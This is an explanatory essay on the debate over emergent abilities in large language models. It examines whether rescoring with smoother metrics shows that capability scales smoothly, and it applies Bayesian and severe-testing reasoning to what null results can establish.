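# Whether failing to observe a jump in AI capability shows that capability scales smoothly

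## What is being claimed when someone says capability scales smoothly?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Developers have improved these programs largely by making them bigger, and researchers disagree about whether the improvement comes gradually or in jumps. On some tests, small models scored near zero and large ones did well, with little in between. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of the apparent jumps to how researchers had scored the answers. Many readers concluded that capability grows smoothly. Whether that follows depends on what "smoothly" means, and people in this debate use the word in at least four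 ways.

### Scale, loss and scores

The word fragments are called tokens. Training means running the model over a great deal of text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine its output. Scale is the size of that effort, measured in parameters, tokens of training text or computation. These usually rise together, but not always. Wei and colleagues point out that the model Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but used about as much computation. A curve that looks steep when plotted against parameters may therefore look different when plotted against computation.

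The standard measure of progress in training is the loss. Take a text the model has not seen, look up the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, charge a penalty of −ln p, and average. A probability of one half costs 0.69; one in a hundred costs 4.6. Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls with scale along a very regular curve. For a model with N parameters and ample data they fitted

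L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, wherever on the curve one starts. Some of their trends ran across more than seven orders of magnitude.

A scaling law is the best-supported meaning of smooth scaling, but it is still a fit to data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds to the law a floor that the loss approaches as scale grows. It treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope differs between experimental regimes.

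Loss averages over every token in a text, while an ability such as adding numbers affects only a few of them. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that a smooth fall in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, much as an economy's growth figures don't show which inventions produced the growth.

Researchers measure abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions. BIG-bench, which supplied many of the disputed cases, contains 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* A metric then turns the model's outputs into a score. Exact match gives a point for a perfectly correct answer and nothing otherwise. A continuous metric gives graded credit, such as the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

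Chance also affects whether scaling looks smooth. Training starts from random parameter values, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices. Training the same design with a different seed produces another, independent model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a counting task with hundreds of seeds. On the same data and settings, the score jumped at a certain model size with seed 93 but rose in a nearly straight line with seed 205. These two seeds were the extremes of the collection, chosen for contrast. Still, most published scaling plots show a single run at each size, so a reader cannot tell which kind of seed produced them.

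### Emergent abilities, as first defined

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance stays near random until scale reaches some threshold, then rises well above random. They compare this to a phase transition, the physics term for changes like water freezing.

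Their first example is three-digit addition and subtraction, and two-digit multiplication. The GPT-3 and LaMDA model families scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply above chance, GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. The threshold evidently depends on the model family as well as the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats starker figures for three-digit addition alone: 1 percent correct at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion, and 80 percent at 175 billion. These figures include no model between the last two sizes, which differ by a factor of thirteen, so they are consistent with either a sudden break at 100 billion parameters or a steady climb across the whole gap.

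Schaeffer and colleagues identify two properties that made such cases interesting, and both became disputed. Sharpness means that the ability seems to go from absent to present all at once, and unpredictability means that nobody could foresee the scale at which it does so. Sharpness comes from the description of the plot, not from the one-line definition, which an ability that grew gradually from nothing would also satisfy.

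Performance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, proved hard to predict. GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a larger model without the architectural changes they had proposed, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

### Four things people call a jump

In mathematics, a discontinuity is a break in a curve, a point where even the smallest increase in scale changes the score by some definite amount. Parameters come in whole numbers, so the idea applies only to an idealised curve. Hardly anyone claims that capability is discontinuous in parameter count. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later blog post answering critics, grants that it seems unlikely for a model with 1,000,000 parameters to guess at random while one with 1,000,001 gets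 90 percent right. Layers, the stages in which a model processes its input, are a better candidate. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. But one extra layer is a large addition to a small model (a third layer makes a two-layer model roughly 50 percent larger), so even a hard threshold in layers does not separate near-identical models.

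A steep rise, which can be continuous, is an increase of at least a stated size within a stated narrow range of scale. Without those two numbers, the claim has no definite meaning. This is the most testable of the meanings, and the word "jump" on its own is best reserved for it. Smooth scaling is then improvement that contains no jump of the stated size.

An unpredicted rise is one that was not predicted from smaller models' results. Whether a rise counts as unpredicted depends on the forecast as well as the curve, since a better method or one more data point can make the same rise predictable. Wei bases his defence on this unpredictability. He argues that even if a finer series of model sizes showed an unbroken curve, performance would be flat below some threshold and rise above it, and nobody could extrapolate the rise from the flat part.

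The remaining meaning concerns the inside of the model. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reserve "emergence" for cases where a system reorganises so that a new, shorter description predicts its behaviour. Their main example is fluid dynamics, which predicts the flow of a liquid without tracking its molecules. They don't require an abrupt change, and Berti and colleagues likewise hold that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense.

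Each of the four can occur alone. The scores below are invented. A rise counts as steep if it reaches 30 points within one doubling of parameters, and as unpredicted if a forecaster who extends the pattern from the three smallest models misses by more than 5 points.

| Invented family | 1bn | 2bn | 4bn | 8bn | 16bn | Only jump present | Sense of "smooth" that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
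| Staircase | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | discontinuity | unbroken |
| Storehouse | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | steep rise | gradual |
| Late starter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | unpredicted rise | predictable |
| Changed method | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | reorganisation | same mechanism throughout |

The Staircase models take a test of 100 questions with no partial credit. Their score can move only in whole points, so the curve breaks at every step, yet it climbs evenly and anyone could extend it. (The other families receive graded credit, which leaves their curves unbroken.)

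The Storehouse models memorise entries from a long list, and the number of entries they can hold is proportional to their size. The last doubling in size adds 40 points. A forecaster who noticed the score doubling each time would have predicted the last score exactly, and the large model works the same way as the small one. The scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the number of parameters, and look steep only on the logarithmic axis that researchers normally use. Some critics say the same of emergent abilities in general. Wei replies that developers enlarge models by multiplication (PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), and that the spike in arithmetic is still visible on a linear axis. A definition of "jump" therefore has to specify the axis as well as the numbers.

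Late starter models also memorise, beginning with common facts that are not on the test. They need more than 4 billion parameters to have room for the rarer facts that are on the test. The forecast for the largest model is 20, and the result is 40.

The Changed method family has the same scores as the Staircase at every size shown. Up to 4 billion parameters, its models recall memorised sums; at 8 billion, they use an addition procedure. That procedure happens to be right about as often as more memorising would have been, so nobody could discover the change from the scores.

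Schaeffer and colleagues describe the curves they obtained with other metrics as "smooth, continuous, predictable". These are separate claims. Measurements at five model sizes can provide evidence against a steep rise between any two of them, but they provide very little evidence about continuity, and testing predictability requires making a forecast and then checking it.

### Between models, or within one training run

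"Jump" is also ambiguous because it can refer to a difference between finished models of different sizes or to a change in a single model as it trains. The horizontal axis may be labeled "compute" in both cases.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the second kind with Pythia, a suite of models that includes copies saved throughout training. The study used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability that a model gave to the correct token stayed very small for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of this rise varied from seed to seed. Some of the smaller models never showed it, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

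The researchers also examined the model's internals and found that the rise coincided with a change in its attention patterns, which govern how much it draws on each earlier token. When they transplanted the later patterns into the earlier copy, that copy gained most of the new performance. The steep rise, measured on a continuous metric, therefore occurred together with an internal reorganisation. Most of the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart, so "abrupt" only means "within about 1,000 steps". The tasks are also elementary.

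A jump during training doesn't determine the shape of a plot across model sizes, because such a plot shows only each run's final score. Suppose every run would eventually jump from 0 to 100, but training always stops at step 100,000. If small models would jump at around step 150,000 and large ones at around 50,000, with little variation between seeds, the plot across sizes shows a jump. If the timing varies widely between seeds, some small models jump before training stops, and the average score rises gradually with size. If models of every size jump before training stops, the plot is flat at 100, even though every run had a jump.

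Conversely, if a task needs a minimum number of layers, a model with enough of them might learn it gradually over training, while a comparison across model sizes shows a step. Even for the loss, Kaplan and colleagues needed separate terms for parameters and training steps, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.76. Doubling the parameters shrinks the first term by about 5 percent, and doubling the steps shrinks the second by about 41 percent. To draw conclusions about model size from evidence about training time, or vice versa, we need some account of how the two are connected.

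### The disputed inference

The argument that many readers drew from the 2023 paper runs as follows.

1. Claimed jumps vanish when researchers score the same outputs with a different metric.
2. Nobody has confirmed a jump that survives such a change.
3. Therefore capability scales smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis. They write in their limitations section that nothing in the paper should be taken as a claim that large language models cannot display emergent abilities. Others have still read the paper as showing that capability scales smoothly. Quanta Magazine's summary described the abilities as developing "gradually and predictably", but added that this depends on how one measures them. As recently as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* illustrated the paper's argument by stating that the underlying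 metrics follow a smooth, predictable power law across scales.

Premise 1 is true of some cases, but the argument seems to work only if it is true of all cases, or of enough that the rest can be treated as noise. Wei gives a counterexample in which the loss itself shows a large kink on a task of transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet.

Premise 2 is also disputed. Berti and colleagues list several studies that report abrupt changes on continuous metrics, and Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature still showed jump-like improvement under such metrics. The dispute depends largely on what counts as confirmation, which neither side has defined.

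The four meanings of "smooth" cause trouble in the step from the premises to the conclusion. Premise 1 is about steepness, because rescoring changes the shape of a curve. People who accept the conclusion often want it to establish predictability, which requires more. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in the same article that the 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. Changing the metric does not change the model, so a jump that disappears after rescoring is no evidence for or against reorganisation. A defender of the inference has to use "smooth" in one sense throughout and give some reason to think that a jump of the corresponding kind would have shown up if it were there.

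## How can the choice of metric create a jump?

The premise that jumps vanish under a different metric began with a calculation by Schaeffer and colleagues. They worked out what test scores would look like if a model's underlying skill improved smoothly, and found that two common scoring methods could make the improvement look abrupt. Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact match on long answers may make gradual gains look like emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also appear on classification tests, where the model only has to pick an option.

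### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The derivation starts with an assumption. Suppose that within a family of models, the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α, with c positive and α negative

This has the same form as the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues use it as an illustration and don't insist on the exact curve. Undoing the logarithm in the definition of loss gives the probability of getting one token right:

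p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Now suppose the correct answer is L tokens long, and exact match gives credit only when all L are right. If success on one token is independent of success on the others, the probabilities multiply:

exact match(N) ≈ p(N)^L

Token edit distance is a more forgiving metric. It counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Ignoring answers of the wrong length, its expected value is

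edit distance(N) ≈ L × (1 − p(N))

which is a straight line in p. The table works this through for an answer of five tokens. The sizes assume α = −1, meaning that a model twice as large has half the loss.

| Relative size | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 6.6 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
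| 23 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The smallest model gets half its tokens right, but someone who sees only the exact-match column would think it can hardly do the task. Between the second and third rows, per-token accuracy rises by 20 points, while exact match rises by 42.

In the formula, requiring L correct tokens multiplies the loss by L. Under a power law, this has the same effect as shrinking every model by a fixed factor. In the table's family the factor is five, so a model's chance of getting all five tokens right equals the chance that a model one-fifth its size gets one token right. On the usual logarithmic axis, the exact-match curve therefore has the same shape as the single-token curve but sits further to the right. A longer answer moves the climb to larger models without making it steeper, and the ability seems to appear suddenly because smaller models stay near zero.

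How steeply exact match can rise depends on α, the exponent relating loss to model size. With α = −1, doubling the model's size can add at most 25 percentage points to exact match, however long the answer. With α = −0.076, which Kaplan and colleagues measured on general text, the most it can add is about 2 points. The general scaling law and exact match therefore cannot produce the published jumps by themselves. The loss on the task's own tokens must also fall much faster than the loss on ordinary text.

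Three-digit addition offers a rough check. Under the formula, the loss summed over the whole answer is −ln of the score, so the scores given earlier (1, 8 and 80 percent at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters) correspond to losses of 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. A power law through the first two losses forecasts a score of 72 percent for the largest model. The true value behind "1 percent" could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, so the forecast could be anywhere from 63 to 81 percent. This is a respectable result for the metric explanation, since few people would have guessed 80 percent from 1 and 8. But the exponent here is 0.8 to 0.9, at least ten times the exponent for general text, and a single curve could fit three points by luck.

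The formula's other weak assumption is that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues openly say is false. When a model adds numbers, for example, one wrong carry can spoil several digits. If errors always occurred together, a model with 90 percent success per token would get 90 percent of whole answers right, while the formula gives 59 percent.

Multiple-choice tests need a separate argument, because they have no long answer whose token probabilities multiply together. Under multiple choice grade, a model gets a point if it puts more probability on the right option than on any other. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability on the right one from 0.48 to 0.52 goes from no credit to full credit. The Brier score, a continuous alternative, squares the gap between that probability and 1, so it improves only from 0.27 to 0.23. If every question were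 equally hard for the model, its multiple choice grade would jump from zero to full marks at once, and the metric would make the improvement look steeper than it was in the probabilities. Real test questions differ in difficulty, though, so models start getting them right at different sizes and the total score climbs more gradually.

The number of questions also matters. A model that gets 30 percent of tokens right will produce five correct tokens in a row about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero, and a reader of the plot will conclude that it lacks an ability it has but rarely shows.

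A smooth loss can therefore coexist with a sudden jump in the score. But the smoothness of the loss was an assumption, and experiments are needed to show whether it holds for any particular task.

### The experiments of 2023

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic, which earlier papers had used as a leading example of emergence. They used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to the public in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the researchers scored the outputs by exact match, the jump seen in earlier papers appeared for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size.

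Next they kept exact match but generated more test questions. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answer grew longer, as the formula p^L predicts.

Berti and colleagues dispute how much these plots show, pointing out that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular. They also object that the plots with more test data use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 look like another even step. This objection is fair as far as steepness goes. Above-chance scores in small models count against the claim that those models lacked the ability, but they don't make the later rise any smaller. Here too, the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, so the plots don't show the shape of the rise between them.

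For other model families, the researchers had to rely on public outputs. LaMDA's answers to BIG-bench questions were available, so they picked tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump under multiple choice grade. When they rescored the answers by Brier score, the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues note that this analysis covered three tasks, and that one of them, on Swahili and English proverbs, did not look emergent even under the original metric.

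In their last experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues instead tried to create abrupt jumps through the choice of metric. They used vision models, where as far as they knew nobody had reported abrupt abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, in a range of sizes. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the same networks' scores rose sharply with size. The researchers got a similar effect with networks that recognise handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

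These vision experiments are the cleanest part of the paper because the researchers controlled both the models and the metric. They establish that a metric can create an apparent jump, but not how many of the published jumps in language models arose this way. For that, the paper relies on a count.

### Counting jumps in BIG-bench

Wei compiled the list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models* by hand, and it includes 67 BIG-bench tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues looked up the metric behind each BIG-bench case and found that multiple choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92 percent. Only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics had any cases. The researchers argued that if emergence were a property of models and tasks, it should appear under every reasonable metric.

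But the 92 percent figure means little without knowing how often BIG-bench used those two metrics. About nine in ten people are right-handed, so finding that 92 percent of lottery winners are right-handed wouldn't show that right-handed people are luckier.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) give a partial answer in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, which tests whether a program can predict BIG-bench results. At one stage of cleaning the data, they kept only results scored by exact string match, multiple choice grade or ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures the overlap between a model's text and reference texts. These results made up 93 percent of the records. The paper doesn't give each metric's share, which greatly affects the comparison. If ROUGE-L-Sum accounted for 3 of the 93 percentage points, a result scored by exact string match or multiple choice grade would be only about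 1.3 times as likely to appear on the emergent list as a result scored by any other metric. If it accounted for 30 points, the ratio would be nearly 7.

The comparison is rough because Ye and colleagues count individual results, with a separate record for each model and each number of worked examples, while the 92 percent counts annotated cases. They had also removed tasks that require running a program and subtasks on which every model scored zero. Even so, the figure weakens the argument considerably. Schaeffer and colleagues also classify ROUGE-L-Sum as a sharp metric, meaning one that changes quickly when the error rate changes slightly. Together, the three sharp metrics covered 93 percent of the records, which left few results to test whether gentler metrics also show jumps.

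Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that BIG-bench often scores a task on several metrics, and that a jump appearing under only one of them probably comes from the choice of metric. The hand-made list can't show whether this is so, because its cases are tied to each task's preferred metric. Wei and colleagues had compared metrics on three tasks that require a written answer, and found a sharp rise under every metric BIG-bench supplied, including ones that give partial credit. But some of those partial-credit metrics are questionable too. BLEU, a translation metric based on shared sequences of words, can give a correct three-word answer a score of zero because it contains no four-word sequence to match.

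The researchers also used an automatic measure, the emergence score, which they took from the BIG-bench paper. For a series of models ordered by size, with test scores y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

emergence score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbours)

with a plus sign if the highest value comes at a larger size than the lowest. By this measure, at most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence.

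Berti and colleagues give a counterexample in which four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The emergence score is the range, 85, divided by the square root of the median squared step. The steps are 5, 10 and 70, so the median square is 100, its root is 10, and the emergence score is 8.5. They say the 2023 paper uses a cutoff of 100, although its text defines the score without stating one. With any cutoff near 100, the 70-point jump would not count as emergent.

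If the four results were instead 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 90, the score would be 850. The range is the same and the last two models are still far apart, but the score is a hundred times higher because the early models now barely differ. Results of 0, 0, 0 and 90 show a clear jump but have no score, because the median step is zero. The invented Late starter family from the previous section, which is flat at first and then rises, scores 2.8, lower than the evenly climbing Staircase, which scores 4. The formula also ignores how far apart the models are in size, so it cannot identify a jump in the sense of a stated rise within a stated range of scale.

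### Which metric measures the ability?

Rescoring may also change which ability is being measured. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has an edit distance of 1 because only one digit is wrong, but it is off by 7,000. Conversely, if the right answer is 9999, the answer 10000 is off by one but has an edit distance of 5.

A defender of the 2023 paper can answer that edit distance was chosen because it follows the success rate per token, not to measure closeness between numbers. That is a good reason to use it to test whether a model's outputs change abruptly, but it leaves open whether the model can add. Without knowing how to carry, someone can often guess the first digit of a sum from the leading digits and can always get the last digit from the units column. A model that had learned only those two habits would already have a fairly low edit distance.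 If it then suddenly learned to carry, only the middle digits would improve.

Wei made the practical version of this objection in his 2023 reply. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary, and Wei saw little use in such credit for testing whether a model can add. For many tasks, developers and users care about exact match, and the rise on that metric is real however the underlying probabilities change.

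This seems right about usefulness, but if exact match is only a transformed version of a smoothly improving quantity, a jump in it may matter a great deal to users without reflecting any sudden change in the model. Wei accepts that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it let people predict exact match, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that one did. He wrote that developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but that for some behaviours even half the computation was not enough.

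Ye and colleagues complicate that contrast, because they predicted ordinary test scores without substituting a smooth metric. Their program learned from a random sample of BIG-bench results and then estimated the rest. It explained 94 percent of the variance on emergent tasks and 95 percent on the others. Modified arithmetic, a standard example of emergence, was among the tasks it predicted best. The test was easy because the program had often seen the same task with a similar model or a different number of worked examples. The result shows that a jump already seen in one setting can be easy to predict in another, but not that it could have been predicted before it was first seen.

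Wei's other objection is that performance on some tasks still changes abruptly when measured by loss. Wei and colleagues had checked this with LaMDA on six BIG-bench tasks. On all six, the loss was already improving among small models whose scores had not improved, which supports the metric explanation. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, they also saw an "elbow" in the loss at the model size where the score began to rise sharply. Wei describes the loss on modified arithmetic as slightly smoother than the score. The kink on phonetic transliteration, mentioned earlier, is stronger evidence for his objection.

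That kink is harder to explain away than a jump in exact match or BLEU, because it appears in the quantity that the derivation assumes to be smooth. Along a single power law plotted against the logarithm of size, each doubling reduces the loss by less than the doubling before. A point where the loss starts falling faster, as the kink's coincidence with the rising score suggests, does not fit such a curve. It is a kink in one family of models on one task, judged by eye. (Later researchers ran larger tests with continuous metrics, which a later section takes up.)

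On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probability of the right answer rose as the models grew, but so did that of the wrong answers. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, which raised both averages. At a certain size the two averages separated, and the test score rose substantially. So the smooth early improvement in the loss came at least partly from less extreme probabilities. It may not have meant that small models were getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, the ability the test was meant to measure.

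### How far the paper's claim extends

Schaeffer and colleagues made their claim more cautious between versions. In the preprint of May 2023, they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The same month, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage disappears when the metrics are changed. He also said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". These statements gave some encouragement to readers who inferred a general law of smooth, foreseeable progress.

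In the final version of their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues call metric choice "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They also discuss another explanation, that the scaling law itself has breaks, and accept that both could be true, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to.

They add in their limitations section that they could not query several of the models with claimed emergent abilities, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. This gap is large, since Wei's list puts 42 of the 67 BIG-bench tasks under a PaLM model and all 51 tasks from another benchmark, a collection of school and professional exams, under Chinchilla. The researchers also grant that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no study of whether people's judgments of ability have thresholds. The section opens with the disclaimer mentioned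 earlier, also in the preprint, that the paper does not rule out emergent abilities.

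## When does failing to find a jump count as evidence that there is none?

Concluding that there are no jumps because nobody has confirmed one that survives rescoring is an argument from ignorance, which treats a claim as false because nobody has shown it to be true. Schaeffer and colleagues did not draw that conclusion. The reasoning is faulty because it supports the opposite conclusion equally well. Nobody has proved that every ability scales smoothly, so by the same reasoning some abilities must jump.

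Some arguments from missing evidence are good. If a bear had walked past the cabin last night, there would be tracks in the snow. There are none, so no bear came. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens 2011) uses this example and credits the philosopher Douglas Walton with explaining why it works. Good arguments of this kind need an extra premise, that if the claim were true, we would have evidence of it. For language models, the premise is that if capability had jumped, researchers would have noticed by now. How probable this is depends on how they looked.

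### How much a null result is worth

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", often used to answer such arguments, is false as a general rule. If finding tracks in the snow would make a bear more likely, then tracks must be more probable with a bear than without one. Finding no tracks is therefore more probable if there is no bear, so it makes a bear less likely. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses the name "risk principle" for the idea that a test that could have counted in favour of a hypothesis could also have counted against it.

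Stephens adds that someone has to have looked, since a person who stays indoors sees no tracks whether or not a bear came. The searcher must also take into account everything known about the search. If a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, bare snow is no evidence that a bear stayed away. An analyst who fits a smooth curve to the scores and then looks for jumps in that curve has the same problem, because the curve will look smooth whether or not capability jumped.

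What the slogan gets right is that the evidence may be very weak. Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

odds of smooth after the search = odds before × P(no detection given smooth) / P(no detection given jump)

"Smooth" here means that there is no jump of the stated size. The numerator is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the test indicates a jump when there is none. The denominator is 1 minus the statistical power, which is the probability that the test detects the jump if there is one. The table assumes even prior odds and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

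| Statistical power | Ratio in favour of smooth | Belief in smooth after no detection | Belief in a jump after a detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 54% | 80% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% | 91% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | 95% |

Weak tests are lopsided. At 20 percent power, finding a jump would be substantial news, while finding none barely changes anything.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. If the difference the researchers cared about existed, the trial had a 5 percent chance of a statistically significant result, about the same chance as if there were no difference, given the conventional threshold. Failing to find a significant difference was therefore almost no evidence against a difference of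 that size, yet the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

Power is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on the kind of jump. Suppose a test has 95 percent power against large jumps, 20 percent power against small ones, and a 5 percent false positive rate. One reader thinks nine in ten jumps would be large, and another thinks one in ten would be. Both initially assign a 50 percent probability to smooth scaling. After a null result, the first reader raises that probability to 88 percent and the second to 57 percent. If the test had detected a jump, they would have disagreed less, assigning probabilities of 95 and 85 percent to a jump.

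The philosopher Elliott Sober takes the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to mean that absence of evidence is usually only weak evidence of absence. In a reply to Sober, Strevens proposes that it means absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. Their example is an expedition that looks for a fossil intermediate between two species and doesn't find one. The strength of this evidence depends on how probable the failure would be if the intermediate had existed. That probability depends on where the animals lived, how they died and what became of their remains, and scientists have no agreed values for any of these. They can therefore agree that the failure is evidence against the intermediate, but not on how strong that evidence is.

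He presents this as an interpretation and does not defend it. He concedes the extreme consequence that no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence against the existence of a fossil form unless the search covered everywhere. The problem is milder for jumps, because researchers can add an artificial jump of a chosen size and shape to smooth data and count how often their analysis finds it. This gives the analysis's statistical power for jumps of that size and shape, but it does not show which sizes and shapes are likely.

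### Refuting a reported jump

Stephens mentions a distinction other logicians have drawn between showing that a claim is false and showing that an argument for it is faulty. Much of the confusion about the 2023 paper comes from treating these as the same thing.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a capability jumped, then sees a report of a jump measured by exact match. If the reader assumes the test has 50 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the report raises that probability to 91 percent. Then someone shows that exact match would have been just as likely to show a jump if the model's underlying skill had improved smoothly. The false-alarm rate therefore equals the power, so the report is not evidence of a jump, and the probability should return to 50 percent. It should not fall further, because discrediting the report does not provide evidence against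 a jump. A search that found nothing, with 95 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would provide that evidence and lower the probability to 5 percent.

The rescoring experiments also served as a small search for real jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA's answers by Brier score, a real jump might have shown up again, but none did. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the new metric could have shown a jump. Edit distance, as the last section explained, might fall only gently when a model suddenly learns to carry. The strength also depends on how many tasks the researchers checked. Suppose one task in fifty has a real jump. A perfect test on three randomly chosen tasks would find one about 6 percent of the time, and it would take about 150 tasks to reach 95 percent. Finding no jump in the LaMDA tasks is stronger evidence than finding none in the same number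 of random tasks, because the LaMDA tasks had already shown a jump under a harsher metric and so were more likely to contain a real one.

Defenders of smooth scaling can also argue that if reported jumps keep turning out to be artefacts, readers should trust the next report less. I think this is right, but the track record is evidence about the models only if the checks would not have classified a real jump as an artefact.

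### From "not significant" to "smaller than this"

Most null results come from significance tests. Researchers calculate the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. If this probability, called the p-value, is under 5 percent, they call the result significant. A larger p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect, and they might be just as unsurprising if there were one. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials without significant results, of which only 30 percent were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference between treatments.

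Suppose researchers fit a smooth curve to smaller models' scores and extend it to predict a large model's score. The large model beats the prediction by 7.5 points. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that gap, is 5 points. A gap has to reach about 10 points to be significant, so the researchers report no significant jump.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo would ask whether the test could have detected a jump. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she argues that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if researchers did little or nothing that would have refuted it. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) defines the severity with which a claim passes as the probability that the test would have given a result less favourable to the claim if the claim were false. It illustrates the идea with a character, Ms Rosy, who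 reads an insignificant result as proof that any effect is absent or tiny.

In terms of the example above, which has the same proportions as theirs, Ms Rosy infers that the true excess is at most 2.5 points. But if it were 2.5, a result of 7.5 or lower would still occur 84 percent of the time, so her claim passes with a severity of only 0.16. The claim that the excess is at most 16 points passes with a severity above 0.95, because a larger jump would almost certainly have produced a higher score. The null result is therefore good evidence against big jumps but very poor evidence against small ones.

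In an equivalence test, researchers assume that the effect is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, then check whether the data would be surprising if so. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends two one-sided tests, one against a positive effect of that size and one against a negative effect. For upward jumps, one is enough. With a margin of 20 points, a result of 7.5 or lower would occur less than 1 percent of the time if the true jump were at the margin, so the researchers can reject a jump that large. With a margin of 10 points, it would occur 31 percent of the time, so they can't. In that case they have neither detected a jump nor ruled one out, and Lakens calls the result undetermined.

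No version of the test can show that an effect is exactly zero, so it cannot show that a curve has no jump of any size. Ruling out smaller differences also takes more observations. Lakens calculates that comparing two groups takes about 70 observations in each to rule out a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 1,700 in each to rule out a tenth of one (with 80 percent power if the true difference is zero).

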